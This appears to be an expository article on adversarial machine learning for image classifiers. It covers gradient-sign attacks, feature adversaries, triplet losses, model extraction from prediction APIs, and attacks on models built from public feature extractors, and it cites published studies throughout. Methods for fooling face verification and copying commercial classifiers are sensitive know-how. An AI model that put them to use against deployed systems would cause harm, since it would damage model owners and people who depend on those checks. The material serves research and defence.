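# Feature-space adversarial examples, triplet losses and their use in model extraction

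## Features, adversarial images, triplet losses and model extraction

A feature-space adversarial example is an image that looks like one thing to a person but whose internal representation in a neural network is close to that of a quite different image. Researchers first studied such images as a weakness of image classifiers. Some later used them for model extraction, which means copying a model through its answers. In the CloudLeak attack of 2020, for example, researchers sent such images as queries to commercial classifiers and trained copies on the answers. Work on this subject also uses the triplet loss, a formula from face recognition.

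### From pixels to a label

An image classifier takes in an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, or 150,528 numbers in total. The network passes this list through a series of layers. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) defines a layer as a linear operation followed by a non-linear one. The linear operation multiplies the layer's input by a table of weights and adds a constant, the bias, to each result. The non-linear operation is a fixed function, commonly the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Convolutional networks, a standard design for images, apply the same few weights to every small window of the image, such as three by three pixels, so they need far fewer weights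 than a network that connects every input to every output.

The numbers that inner layer k outputs for an image x are the network's features for that image, written φ_k(x). The network's design doesn't determine what each feature stands for, so researchers have to find out by experiment. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) examined which parts of real photographs most strongly activated the features of a trained network. Second-layer features responded to corners and edges, third-layer features to textures, fourth-layer features to things like dog faces and birds' legs, and fifth-layer features to whole objects in varied poses. A later review, *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), describes the same general progression but warns that such interpretations are subjective, since they usually rest on researchers' visual inspection. They can also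 easily be wrong. In the 2013 work, the photographs that activated one fifth-layer feature seemed to have little in common, but the feature was responding to the grass in the background.

The last layer produces one raw score, or logit, for each class. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability, and that probability is the classifier's confidence. A decision boundary is the set of inputs where two classes tie for the highest probability, so the smallest change can switch the label.

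Training sets the network's weights by reducing a loss function, which measures how far the network's probabilities are from the correct labels. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the true class. The training program computes the gradient of the loss, which shows how fast the loss would change with a small change in each weight. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many batches of images.

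### Gradients with respect to pixels

The same calculation works with the weights held still and the pixels free to move. The gradient then gives, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, built the fast gradient sign method on this:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the training loss, θ the weights and y the correct label. Every pixel value moves up or down by the same amount ε, according to the sign of its gradient. In their demonstration, a step of about the smallest size an 8-bit image can record changed a network's label for a photograph of a panda to "gibbon".

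Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the large effect of small perturbations mainly to the number of inputs. Take a single linear unit with n inputs and weights of average size m. If every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output grows by εmn. The effect therefore grows with n, although no pixel value changes by more than ε. With 150,528 inputs, an average weight of 0.01 and ε of 1/255, the output shifts by about 5.9. Random noise of the same size has an expected effect of zero, because the positive and negative contributions cancel on average. Goodfellow and colleagues used this method to raise the error rate of a simple linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%, with a fairly large ε of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. For deep networks, the linear account is only an approximation. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues reviewed several rival explanations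 in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) and still called the cause an open question.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that the single-step method is designed for speed, not for finding the smallest sufficient change. Iterative versions take many smaller steps, recompute the gradient after each one, and clip every pixel to within ε of its original value. An untargeted attack raises the loss for the correct label and accepts any wrong label that results, while a targeted attack lowers the loss for one chosen wrong label. Both produce label adversaries because they aim only to change the final label, whereas feature adversaries target the representation at an inner layer.

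All of these attacks need some measure of the size of the change to the image, r = x' − x. The L-infinity size of r is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 size is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The two measures can rank the same pair of changes in opposite order. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, shifting all 150,528 of them by 1/255 gives an L-infinity size of about 0.004 and an L2 size of about 1.52, while switching only one value from 0 to 1 gives 1 on both measures. An attacker under an L-infinity limit may therefore change every pixel slightly, and one under an L2 limit may concentrate the change in a few places. Both limits only approximate what a person would notice.

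Distances between features are also an unreliable guide to what people see. Computer vision researchers had often treated the distance between a convolutional network's features as an approximation of perceived difference. Goodfellow and colleagues remarked that this approximation must be flawed if the network puts two images that no person can tell apart into completely different classes.

An attacker needs the network's weights to compute a pixel gradient exactly. In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the architecture and parameters, while in a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Black-box attackers have often relied on transferability, the tendency of adversarial images made on one model to frequently fool another. They can compute gradients on a model of their own and hope that the resulting images also fool the target.

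### The triplet loss

Label adversaries push an image away from one class or towards another. The triplet loss instead works on distances between features, and it is not ordinarily used for attacks. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015) used it in *FaceNet* to train a face recognition network at Google. They wanted the network's features to be close together for two photographs of the same person and far apart for photographs of different people, so that a simple distance threshold could decide whether two faces match.

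Each training item is a set of three photographs. The anchor, a, shows some person. The positive, p, is another photograph of the same person, and the negative, n, shows someone else. With f(x) for the features that the network outputs and M for the margin, the loss on one triplet is

max(0, ‖f(a) − f(p)‖² − ‖f(a) − f(n)‖² + M)

The loss is zero once the anchor is closer to the positive than to the negative by at least M, measured in squared distance. Until then it is positive, and the training program uses its gradient with respect to the weights to pull the matching pair's feature vectors together and push the other pair's apart. Training changes the weights, not the photographs. Schroff and colleagues set M to 0.2 and scaled every feature vector to length one, so squared distances run from 0 to 4.

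Suppose each photograph has only two features, and the anchor is at (1, 0), the positive at (0.6, 0.8) and the negative at (0.8, −0.6). The squared distance from the anchor is 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.8 to the positive and 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.4 to the negative. The negative is closer, and with a margin of 0.2 the loss is 0.8 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. Suppose training then moves the positive to (0.8, 0.6) and the negative to (0.6, −0.8), leaving the anchor where it was. The squared distances are now 0.4 and 0.8, and the sum is 0.4 − 0.8 + 0.2 = −0.2, so the loss is zero and this triplet no longer contributes to training. A larger margin requires more separation before the loss reaches zero. With a margin of 0.5, the same positions would give a loss of 0.1, and training would continue to separate the pairs.

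Satisfied triplets contribute nothing to the loss, so the choice of triplets matters. Schroff and colleagues searched each batch for negatives close to the anchor. The hardest negatives could make early training collapse, with the network giving every face the same features. Schroff and colleagues found it helped to pick negatives slightly further from the anchor than the positive was, but still inside the margin.

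Margins from different papers are not directly comparable because authors measure distance differently. For instance, Li, Yi and colleagues (2019) use unsquared distances in the loss in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Training*. In the example after training, the unsquared L2 distances are about 0.63 and 0.89, which satisfy a margin of 0.3 only if they are squared. FeatureFool, the attack method behind CloudLeak, uses the triplet loss formula but holds the weights fixed and changes pixels.

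### Model extraction

Many companies sell access to classifiers that stay on the company's servers. A customer sends an input and gets a prediction back. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed that the predictions alone could be enough to copy the model. An attacker can copy the simplest models by solving equations. A logistic regression with d inputs has d + 1 unknown parameters, and each confidence value the service returns gives one equation, so d + 1 well-chosen queries are usually enough. On Amazon's service, the researchers used 650 queries to copy one such model, a classifier of handwritten digits, and their copy matched it on every input they tested. They had trained the target models themselves, in their own accounts.

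Equations like these rarely work on deep networks, so attackers commonly use a loop. The attacker picks a set of inputs, sends them to the victim model, records the answers, and trains a substitute model on those inputs with the victim's answers in place of true labels. In some methods, the substitute helps choose the next batch of queries. The loop runs until the query budget is spent. Budgets exist because services charge per query and can limit the rate; in 2016 Google's minimum price was $0.50 per thousand predictions. How much the attacker learns from each query depends on what the service returns. Jagielski and colleagues list the possible outputs from least to most informative: the top label alone, the top label with its confidence, the confidences of the top few classes, those of all classes, and the raw logits.

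A substitute model can be graded on accuracy or agreement, which are easy to confuse. Accuracy is the share of test inputs on which the substitute gives the true label. Agreement, which many papers call fidelity and Tramèr and colleagues call "extraction accuracy", is the share on which it gives the same label as the victim, right or wrong. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) describes accuracy as measured against the dataset's labels and fidelity as measured against the victim's. If a victim is right on 90 out of 100 images, a substitute that reproduces all its answers has 100% agreement and 90% accuracy, while one that gets every image right has 90% agreement and 100% accuracy. A substitute that is also right on 90 images but wrong on a different ten has only 80% agreement.

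On ordinary test images, a substitute's accuracy and its agreement with the victim tend to be close, since they can differ by no more than the victim's error rate. Jagielski and colleagues extracted a classifier that was 95.75% accurate on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. With 250 queries and plain training on the victim's answers, their substitute reached 53.35% accuracy and 53.61% agreement. With 4,000 queries, it reached 86.51% and 87.37%. A training method that also used unlabeled images did better with only 250 queries, reaching 87.98% accuracy and 88.79% agreement. However, it assumed that the attacker had the victim's own training images without the labels, which is a generous assumption.

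Agreement between models can be much lower on adversarial images and random noise than on ordinary images. In another experiment, Jagielski and colleagues trained ten models on identical answers from one victim, a classifier of clothing pictures, and varied only the random elements of training. The models agreed on 93.4% of test images, 67.1% of adversarial images made with the fast gradient sign method, and 60.2% of random noise images. A single agreement figure therefore means little without knowing which inputs it was measured on. The experiment also suggests a limit to how closely a substitute trained on a victim's answers can match the victim, since part of the substitute's behavior depends on chance.

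Stealing a weights file gives an attacker the victim's exact network without any queries, while extraction produces new weights, often in a different architecture. Even unlimited queries could not identify the original weights, because different weights can produce the same outputs. In a ReLU network, for example, one can double the weights and bias going into a unit and halve the weights coming out without changing the network's outputs. At best, an attacker who sees only the answers can build a model that behaves identically on every input. Jagielski and colleagues came close to this for networks with one hidden layer, using a method that computes weights directly and needs logits at very high numerical precision. A substitute from the training loop is a less exact copy, and its inner features need not resemble the victim's even where the labels agree.

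An attacker who has extracted a substitute model has white-box access to it and can use it to make adversarial images for the victim. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, still list this among the consequences of extraction. Adversarial examples can also help with extraction itself. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, describe query selection as the search for the most informative set of inputs within the budget, and name adversarial examples as one source of such inputs. If a small change to an image flips its label, a decision boundary must run between the original and the changed image, so the changed image lies near the boundary. The victim's answer there helps to locate the boundary, whereas deep inside a class almost any competent substitute will already match the victim. Li and colleagues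 likewise take it as a premise that adversarial examples carry more information about the boundary than normal ones. The premise is plausible but weaker than it looks, because the unchanged image is also near that boundary, and the boundary belongs to the model on which the attacker made the adversarial image, which may not be the victim's.

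## Feature adversaries: making one image resemble another inside a network

A label adversary only has to cross a decision boundary, so its features may end up anywhere in the region that the network assigns to the wrong class, including parts where no real photograph's features lie. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (2016), Sabour, Cao and colleagues instead took a source image and a guide image of a different class, and searched for a slightly changed source whose features at an inner layer match the guide's. They named the results feature adversaries. Later researchers also used such images, abbreviated FA, as queries for model extraction.

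### The objective and the solver

The attacker solves this problem for the changed image x':

minimise ‖φ_k(x') − φ_k(x_g)‖² subject to ‖x' − x_s‖∞ < δ

The first expression is the squared L2 distance between the features of the changed image and those of the guide image. The second keeps each pixel within δ of its value in the source image. Neither expression includes a class label. Wiyatno and colleagues note that the attacker has to supply a target image and a layer instead of the target label that earlier attacks needed.

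Suppose layer k had only two features, with the source at (4, 0) and the guide 5 away at (0, 3). If the changed image reaches (0.4, 2.7), its remaining distance to the guide is √(0.16 + 0.09) = 0.5, or 0.1 of the original distance. Sabour and colleagues used this ratio as their main measure of success. A ratio below 0.5 means that the changed image's features lie closer to the guide than to the source.

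The gradient of the objective with respect to the pixels is 2A(x')ᵀ(φ_k(x') − φ_k(x_g)), where A(x') is the Jacobian, a table with one row per feature and one column per pixel value. Each entry is the rate at which that feature changes with that pixel value. The gradient for each pixel value is therefore twice the sum of the remaining feature mismatches, each multiplied by the rate at which that feature changes with the pixel value.

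Sabour and colleagues searched for the adversarial image with L-BFGS-B, a standard solver for problems with many variables. Plain gradient descent uses only the slope of the objective at the current point. Newton's method also uses the curvature, which allows longer and better-aimed steps, but for the 154,587 input values of their main network, a full table of second derivatives would have about 24 billion entries. L-BFGS needs little memory because it estimates the curvature from the last few steps and the changes in gradient between them. The final B stands for bounds, meaning that each variable gets its own lower and upper limit. This suits an L-infinity constraint, which limits the change to each pixel value separately, better than an L2 constraint, which limits the combined change across all pixels. With an L-infinity limit of δ = 10, a pixel value of 120 may end anywhere between 110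 and 130.

Szegedy and colleagues used L-BFGS in 2014 to make label adversaries. They added a penalty to the loss for the size of the change to the image, and searched for the penalty weight that gave the smallest change that still produced the wrong label. Sabour and colleagues replaced the label loss with the feature distance and the penalty with a fixed limit, so their solver can change the image by any amount up to that limit to bring its features closer to the guide's.

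Sabour and colleagues set δ to 10 on the 0–255 scale of pixel values for most experiments, which is about 4% of the range and roughly ten times the step in the panda demonstration. They found that this value gave convincing results with negligible visible distortion for most images, across several networks and layers, so they didn't have to tune it for each image. They raised it only for layers near the input. Larger values produced visible noise, but it showed little or no trace of the guide image. They judged visibility by looking at the images and report no test with other observers. They considered the L-infinity size of a change a better measure than its L2 size of what people notice.

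### How close the features get

Most of the experiments used Caffenet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its FC7 layer has 4,096 features and comes just before the layer that computes the class scores. Sabour and colleagues drew 100 random source-guide pairs and matched features at FC7 with δ = 10. None of the images kept the source's label, and 95% took the guide's. They repeated the experiment on AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG CNN-S, and on two versions of AlexNet trained wholly or partly on photographs of scenes. Again no image kept the source's label, and 97% to 100% took the guide's.

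These label results follow almost directly from the feature match. Caffenet's last layer takes only the FC7 features as input, so images with nearly the same FC7 features get nearly the same class scores. It is more surprising that such small pixel changes allow so close a match. At FC7 the average distance ratio was 0.32 with δ = 5 and 0.12 with δ = 10. In a test of more than 20,000 pairs with δ = 5, the solver failed to bring the ratio below 0.8 in only 0.1% of cases. The guides in that test came from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, but there were only 20 source images, five of them picked by hand.

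In FC7 feature space, a feature adversary was typically much closer to its guide than other images of the guide's class were to their own nearest neighbours. It was also usually far from its source. With δ = 10, only 8% of adversaries were closer to their source than two images of the source's class were to each other on average.

Early layers were much harder to match. At Conv2, the second convolutional layer, the ratio was still 0.79 with δ = 5 and 0.66 with δ = 10, and it fell only to 0.45 at δ = 25, where the noise is easier to see. Part of the reason may be the number of features. The input has about 38 pixel values for every FC7 feature, so there are many ways to produce a given set of FC7 features. Conv2 has 186,624 features, more than there are pixel values. But the number of features doesn't fully explain the difficulty, because Sabour and colleagues got closer to the guide at Conv3,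 with 64,896 features, than at an earlier layer, Norm2, with only 43,264.

### How feature adversaries differ from label adversaries

A feature adversary is usually misclassified, so the label alone can't distinguish it from an adversarial image made only to change the label. Sabour and colleagues compared the two kinds by where their features lie among those of real photographs and by which units they activate.

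The first comparison used nearest neighbours. For 100 pairs on each network, they found the three training images closest to the adversary in feature space, excluding the guide, and the three closest to the guide. On Caffenet the two sets were identical for 71% of pairs and shared at least two images for 95%. On the other five networks the sets were identical for 72% to 91% of pairs. They also ranked each image within its class by its average distance to its three nearest neighbours, which measures how crowded its part of the feature space is. The adversary's rank differed from the guide's by a median of about 6 percentile points on Caffenet and less on the other networks. By contrast, the ranks of label adversaries correlated poorly with those of their nearest neighbours, because even the nearest real image was not very close.

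The second comparison tested whether the adversary lies in the directions along which real images vary. Sabour and colleagues took the 20 real images nearest each guide and fitted a Gaussian distribution to 15 of them by probabilistic principal component analysis, which finds a few main directions in which the points spread out and treats the spread in all other directions as small noise. They then centred the distribution on the guide and computed the likelihood of the adversary, the five remaining neighbours, and the 41st to 50th nearest neighbours. The adversaries fitted the distribution well, and the results were similar whether the guide came from the network's training images or from held-out images. Sabour and colleagues took this as a sign that the effect comes from the representation itself rather than from a failure to generalise beyond the training set. Label adversaries fitted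 poorly in the same test around the nearest real image.

A Gaussian can fit badly if the real images lie along a strongly curved surface, so they added a check that doesn't assume a Gaussian. From a point far outside a group, its members all lie in nearly the same direction, while from a point inside the group they lie all around. For each reference image, they measured the angle between its direction from the adversary and its direction from the guide, then averaged the cosines of these angles. An average of 1 means that the adversary has the same position relative to the reference images as the guide. This check agreed with the Gaussian one. Both results are less surprising at FC7 than they may look, because the solver had already put the adversary closer to the guide than most real images are to their neighbours, and a point that close to a real image will tend to score well on any measure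 of whether it belongs to the group.

The last comparison was of paths through the network. A ReLU unit is active for an image if its output is above zero. For each layer, Sabour and colleagues took the units active for the source or the adversary and computed the share active for both.

| Layer | Feature adversaries | Label adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| C1 (first convolution) | 78% | 94% |
| C3 | 60% | 85% |
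| C5 | 33% | 70% |
| FC7 | 12% | 39% |

In the convolutional layers, the total number of active units hardly changed, so the feature adversaries must have switched off many of the source's units and switched on about as many others. The difference between feature and label adversaries is large at every layer, but the comparison did not control for the size of the pixel change. The label attack minimizes the change, whereas the feature attack can change the pixels as much as δ allows, and a larger change would by itself activate more new units.

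The search method also matters. In a supplement, Sabour and colleagues applied the fast gradient sign method to the feature distance, taking one step of size δ towards the guide's features. The Gaussian around the guide described the resulting images less well than those from L-BFGS-B. Evidently, targeting features is not enough to give an image the properties above, and the solver must also follow the gradient through many small corrections.

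The difference matters in practice for face recognition, because many systems, such as FaceNet, compare features instead of assigning a class. In *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Massoli, Carrara and colleagues ran the feature attack on such a network, using photographs of 500 people. They used L-BFGS-B with limits of 5, 7 and 10, and stopped once a nearest-neighbour rule assigned the changed photograph to the intended person. The attack succeeded in about 96% of targeted attempts at each limit. Label attacks on the same network, with a classification layer added, also produced wrong identities, but they left the features further from the average features of the person named than the feature attack did.

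Massoli and colleagues then tested verification, in which the system accepts two photographs as the same person if the cosine similarity of their features exceeds a threshold. The feature attack with δ = 5 raised the share of pairs showing different people that passed the threshold from 4.0% to 92.8%. A strong label attack lowered the share from 50.5% to 34.9%, but the two results are not fairly comparable because half the pairs in the second test already matched before any attack. A feature match can also be incomplete. When the aim was to stop a photograph from matching others of its true subject, the targeted feature attack with δ = 5 raised the share of pairs below the threshold from 5.4% to only 18.9%. Most of the changed faces thus still matched other photographs of the same person, probably because each search ended at the first change of identity instead of continuing towards the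 guide.

Dong, Su and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, measured more directly how far label adversaries move. They made 500,000 of them, each aimed at one of the ten classes that three networks rated least likely for the image, and compared features in the last convolutional layer. The adversaries were on average 20% to 27% closer to the target class than real images of the original class were, depending on the network. They were also 7% to 34% further from the original class than its real images are from one another. So label adversaries move towards the target class even though their objective doesn't include features, but they stop well short of it. These are averages over whole classes, so they can't be compared directly with the ratio of 0.12 for a single guide.

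### Whether the features look natural

Sabour and colleagues described the features of their adversaries as generic and consistent with natural images. They based this partly on a reconstruction test, which used Mahendran and Vedaldi's method to search for an image that would produce the features at a given layer. For adversaries matched at FC7, reconstructions from early layers resembled the source and those from late layers resembled the guide. In almost all cases the change began at the layer the solver had targeted. For adversaries matched at the earlier layer C3, the reconstruction from C3 was a mixture of the two images.

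The reconstructions are weaker evidence than they seem, since part of their natural appearance may come from the method that produced them. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) points out that inversion methods of this type typically impose a "natural image" prior, an extra term in the search that favours images with the statistics of photographs. The paper also found that networks trained to resist adversarial changes allow direct visualisation of recognisable high-level features.

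A detector that uses many layers gives a different result from a test at one layer. Massoli and colleagues recorded each photograph's features at 16 points in their face recognition network and at each point measured their distance to a representative of each of the 500 people. These 8,000 distances show how the photograph moves, layer by layer, towards or away from each identity. The researchers used these distances to train small networks to tell real photographs from label adversaries, then tested these detectors on feature adversaries, which were not used in training. They scored the detectors by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector gives a random adversarial image a higher score than a random real one. The best detector reached 0.98 on targeted feature adversaries, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

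That result fits the reconstructions. A feature adversary resembles its source image in the early layers and the guide in later ones, whereas a real photograph of the guide's subject would have resembled the guide's class from much earlier on. The features at the targeted layer may look natural even though the sequence of features leading up to them does not. The detectors did much worse on untargeted feature adversaries, where any wrong identity counted as a success. The best AUC there was 0.70, and several detectors did no better than guessing. Massoli and colleagues suggest that untargeted attacks usually find the nearest wrong identity, so their features follow a less unusual path through the network. The attacks also took no account of the detector, so these figures are weak evidence of how well it would work against an attacker who knows about it.

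The pixel changes may be unnatural even where the features are not. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) notes that early layers of convolutional networks keep enough information to reconstruct an image well, yet tiny changes to an image can badly alter its representation. It proposes that these changes consist of noise that is very unlikely to occur in natural images. If so, a network can represent photographs faithfully and still confuse two of them once someone adds the right noise.

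### Two tests of the cause

Goodfellow and colleagues had explained label adversaries mainly by the near-linear behaviour of networks. Sabour and colleagues tested whether the same account covers feature adversaries. If a network is close to linear around the source image, then its features at a nearby image should be close to

φ_k(x_s) + A(x_s)(x' − x_s)

where A(x_s) is the Jacobian at the source. They put this approximation into the objective in place of φ_k(x'), kept the same pixel limit, and solved the problem again. Had the approximation held over the whole range that δ allows, the solver would have found images about as good as before. Instead the images remained at least 80% of the source-guide distance from the guide, while the ordinary method reached 50% or less for layers down to Conv2 when δ was large enough.

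This shows that a single linear approximation at the source image cannot account for feature adversaries. The network may still be nearly linear over shorter distances. L-BFGS-B recomputes the gradient after each step, so it can follow a function that is only locally close to linear. A ReLU layer behaves linearly only while the same units stay active, and by FC7 feature adversaries share few active units with their source, so they lie well beyond the region where the Jacobian computed at the source image is accurate.

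In the other test, Sabour and colleagues checked whether training is responsible by running the attack on Caffenet with random weights. They tried the random values from which training normally starts, and an orthonormal version, in which the weight vectors are at right angles to one another and have equal length. The table gives the average distance ratios.

| Layer and δ | Trained weights | Orthonormal random weights | Ordinary random weights |
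|---|---|---|---|
| FC7, δ = 5 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| FC7, δ = 10 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| FC7, δ = 25 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Conv2, δ = 5 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Conv2, δ = 10 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Conv2, δ = 25 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

At FC7, the orthonormal network was as easy to attack as the trained one. Feature adversaries therefore do not require training on natural images or a flaw in a particular training set. Training may still matter, since the trained network was easier to attack at Conv2, and at FC7 it was easier to attack than the ordinary random network until δ became large. A random network also makes no useful distinction between a dog and a car, so a match between their features contradicts nothing it has learned, whereas trained networks do make such distinctions and are still about as easy to confuse.

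According to the 2015 work on pre-images, Tatu and colleagues showed that added noise could give any two images nearly identical SIFT descriptions. SIFT describes local image structure and was designed by hand, so the result already hinted that learning is not essential to the effect.

### Later accounts of the cause

Mathematicians have since proved results about how small a change to the input will flip the sign of a random network's single output, which is a simpler task than feature matching. For a linear function f(x) = w · x with a random w and d inputs, the output usually has a magnitude of about ‖w‖‖x‖/√d. A step against the gradient changes the output at the rate ‖w‖, so a step of about ‖x‖/√d brings it to zero. With 150,528 inputs, that step is about 0.26% of the length of the image vector.

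*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) extended this to random ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) removed the narrowing requirement for two-layer networks and showed that one gradient step is enough to find an adversarial example. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, covered networks of any fixed depth, with only mild conditions on their widths. Their proof shows that the gradient hardly changes within a fairly large ball around the input, so the network is close to linear there and the argument for w · x still applies. The depth has to be limited because, if it grows fast enough with the input dimension, a random network computes almost the same output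 for every input and has no adversarial examples.

*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves a similar result for non-linear functions other than ReLU. It also points out that isoperimetry explains why adversarial examples are common, but not why a simple gradient step finds them. Isoperimetry is the geometric fact that, in a space with very many dimensions, most points lie close to the edge of any region that fills a sizeable part of the space. The gradient step finds adversarial examples because the network is nearly linear.

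These proofs are compatible with the failure of the linear test on Caffenet, because flipping one sign takes a very short step, much shorter than the step needed to match thousands of features. In a random linear map with d inputs and n outputs, the smallest change that gives one image exactly the features of another is about √(n/d) of the pixel distance between the two images. For the 4,096 features of FC7 and Caffenet's 154,587 inputs, this is about 16%. Caffenet is neither random nor linear, so 16% only indicates the scale, but a network could well be nearly linear over a step of 0.26% and far from linear over one of 16%. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks keep the near-linear behaviour of random ones.

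Evidence from newer trained networks suggests more linearity than Sabour and colleagues found. In *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, Salman, Shams and Liu (2024) minimised the same squared feature distance on ImageBind, which describes each image with 1,024 features. ImageBind includes a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them to one another instead of applying convolutions. They used plain gradient descent in small steps, with no fixed limit on how much the pixels could change, and reported success on every image they tried, with no noticeable visual difference. The procedure also worked on several other vision transformers, including BEiT and Swin. ImageBind classified altered pictures of cats as a dog, a racing car and a zebra.

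Salman and colleagues also examined the Jacobian. With 1,024 rows and 150,528 columns, it must leave at least 149,504 independent directions in which a small change to the pixels has almost no effect on the features. Random steps in these directions changed the features very little. Along the direction that gradient descent took, the features changed about a hundred times faster than along random directions and ten thousand times faster than along the insensitive ones. The measured rates of change agreed well with the Jacobian's predictions, and along a straight line from the original image to the matched one, the similarity of the features changed roughly in proportion to the distance moved. This supports the view that the features respond linearly to small changes near a given image. However, Salman and colleagues did not repeat the earlier test, which would have meant solving the whole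 problem with the Jacobian at the source and then checking where the real features ended up. The difference between transformers and an older convolutional network could also explain the disagreement.

A more recent explanation is superposition, the idea that networks represent more concepts than they have units by giving each concept a direction in feature space and letting the directions overlap. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives the example of ResNet-18, which computes 1,000 class scores from only 512 numbers. When directions overlap, the network detects a concept's true activation plus a contribution from every other active concept, proportional to their overlap. Suppose a concept is absent, but twenty others are each active at 0.5 and each overlaps with it by 0.1. They contribute 20 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 1, the same as if the concept were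 fully present. Ordinary images activate few concepts at once, so the errors stay small, but an attacker can produce combinations that never occur in natural data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports three experiments, on toy models and on ResNet-18, and concludes that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples.

It is less clear how well this explanation covers feature adversaries. If the targeted layer contained unnatural combinations of concepts, that would conflict with the finding that its features closely resemble those of a real guide image. The interference could instead start in earlier layers, where the adversary still differs from both the source and guide images, and build up from there. That would fit the results of detectors that recognised adversaries by their route through the layers, but it remains a conjecture.

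### Failures and transfer

Sabour and colleagues had trouble applying the method to low-resolution images and hand-drawn characters. On LeNet, a small early network, they succeeded with some handwritten digits and some of the small photographs in CIFAR-10. For others, they had to raise δ until traces of the guide became visible. A small image has fewer pixels to change, and noise is easy to see in the large plain areas of a handwritten digit, but they did not test which factor matters.

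Fine-tuning on a narrow set of images caused a different kind of failure. Sabour and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained Caffenet to recognise photographic styles. Matching the raw class scores still worked well, but at FC7 the solver often stopped before getting close to the guide. They suggested that fine-tuning had distorted the general-purpose features, so L2 distance at FC7 was no longer a useful objective. These cases also limit what the random-weight test can show, because further training should not have made such a difference if the architecture alone determined whether the attack worked.

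Sabour and colleagues also tested the adversaries made on each network on the other networks, which misclassified 54% of them on average. The share misclassified because of the attack is somewhat lower, by an unknown amount, because classifiers also make mistakes on ordinary photographs, and Sabour and colleagues do not report how often these networks misclassified the unchanged sources. The other networks usually did not give the adversaries the guide's label, probably because the solver matches the guide only in one network's features, and a network with different weights computes different features from the same pixels. The added noise may disturb another network without moving the image towards the guide. Later methods try to make the match carry over to networks that the attacker has never seen.

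## Attacks on models built on a public feature extractor

Feature adversaries usually lose the guide's label on a network with different weights, but many classifiers start from a network that anyone can download. In transfer learning, a developer copies a published network trained on a large dataset, replaces its last layer, and trains the result on a smaller set of images for a new task. Developers often freeze most of the copied layers, so the weights in those layers don't change during training. An attacker who downloads the same network can then compute exactly the features the victim model uses, even if the rest of the model is secret.

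Copying a published network makes a large difference when training images are scarce. In *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018) trained a face classifier on ten photographs of each of 65 people. It reached 93.47% accuracy when they started from a published face recognition network, but did little better than random guessing when they started from random weights.

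### Why a match at the last frozen layer is enough

Let K be the last frozen layer. The victim model computes the published features φ_K(x) and passes them to its own later layers, which together form some function h. Its output is

F(x) = h(φ_K(x))

Suppose the attacker finds a changed image with φ_K(x') = φ_K(x_g). Then

F(x') = h(φ_K(x')) = h(φ_K(x_g)) = F(x_g)

The victim therefore gives the changed image the same label as the guide, with the same confidence. This holds for every function h, so the attacker doesn't need to know the later weights or the victim's training data. However, the later layers must receive information only through layer K. Some networks, such as ResNet50, have shortcut connections that skip layers, but Wang and colleagues point out that the argument still applies to whole blocks of layers, because each block takes its input only from the block before it.

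In practice the match is only approximate. If h is a single linear layer, it is easy to work out how close the match has to be. Let w_c and b_c be the weights and bias for the guide's label c, and w_j and b_j those for another class j. The guide's score for c exceeds its score for j by

m_j = (w_c − w_j) · φ_K(x_g) + b_c − b_j

If the changed image's features lie within a distance e of the guide's, this lead shrinks by at most e‖w_c − w_j‖. The changed image is therefore certain to get the guide's label if e is below m_j / ‖w_c − w_j‖ for every other class j, which means that e is less than the distance from the guide's features to the nearest decision boundary. For example, with a lead of 6 and a weight difference of length 5, any e below 1.2 is small enough. A larger e can also work, since the difference in features may not point towards the boundary. The attacker can't calculate this limit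 without the victim's weights, so they make e as small as the permitted change to the image allows.

Fine-tuning, which means training the copied layers further, weakens the argument. The victim's features become φ_K(x) + Δ(x), where Δ(x) is the change that fine-tuning makes to the features of image x. In the victim model, the distance between the changed image and the guide is then at most

‖φ_K(x') − φ_K(x_g)‖ + ‖Δ(x') − Δ(x_g)‖

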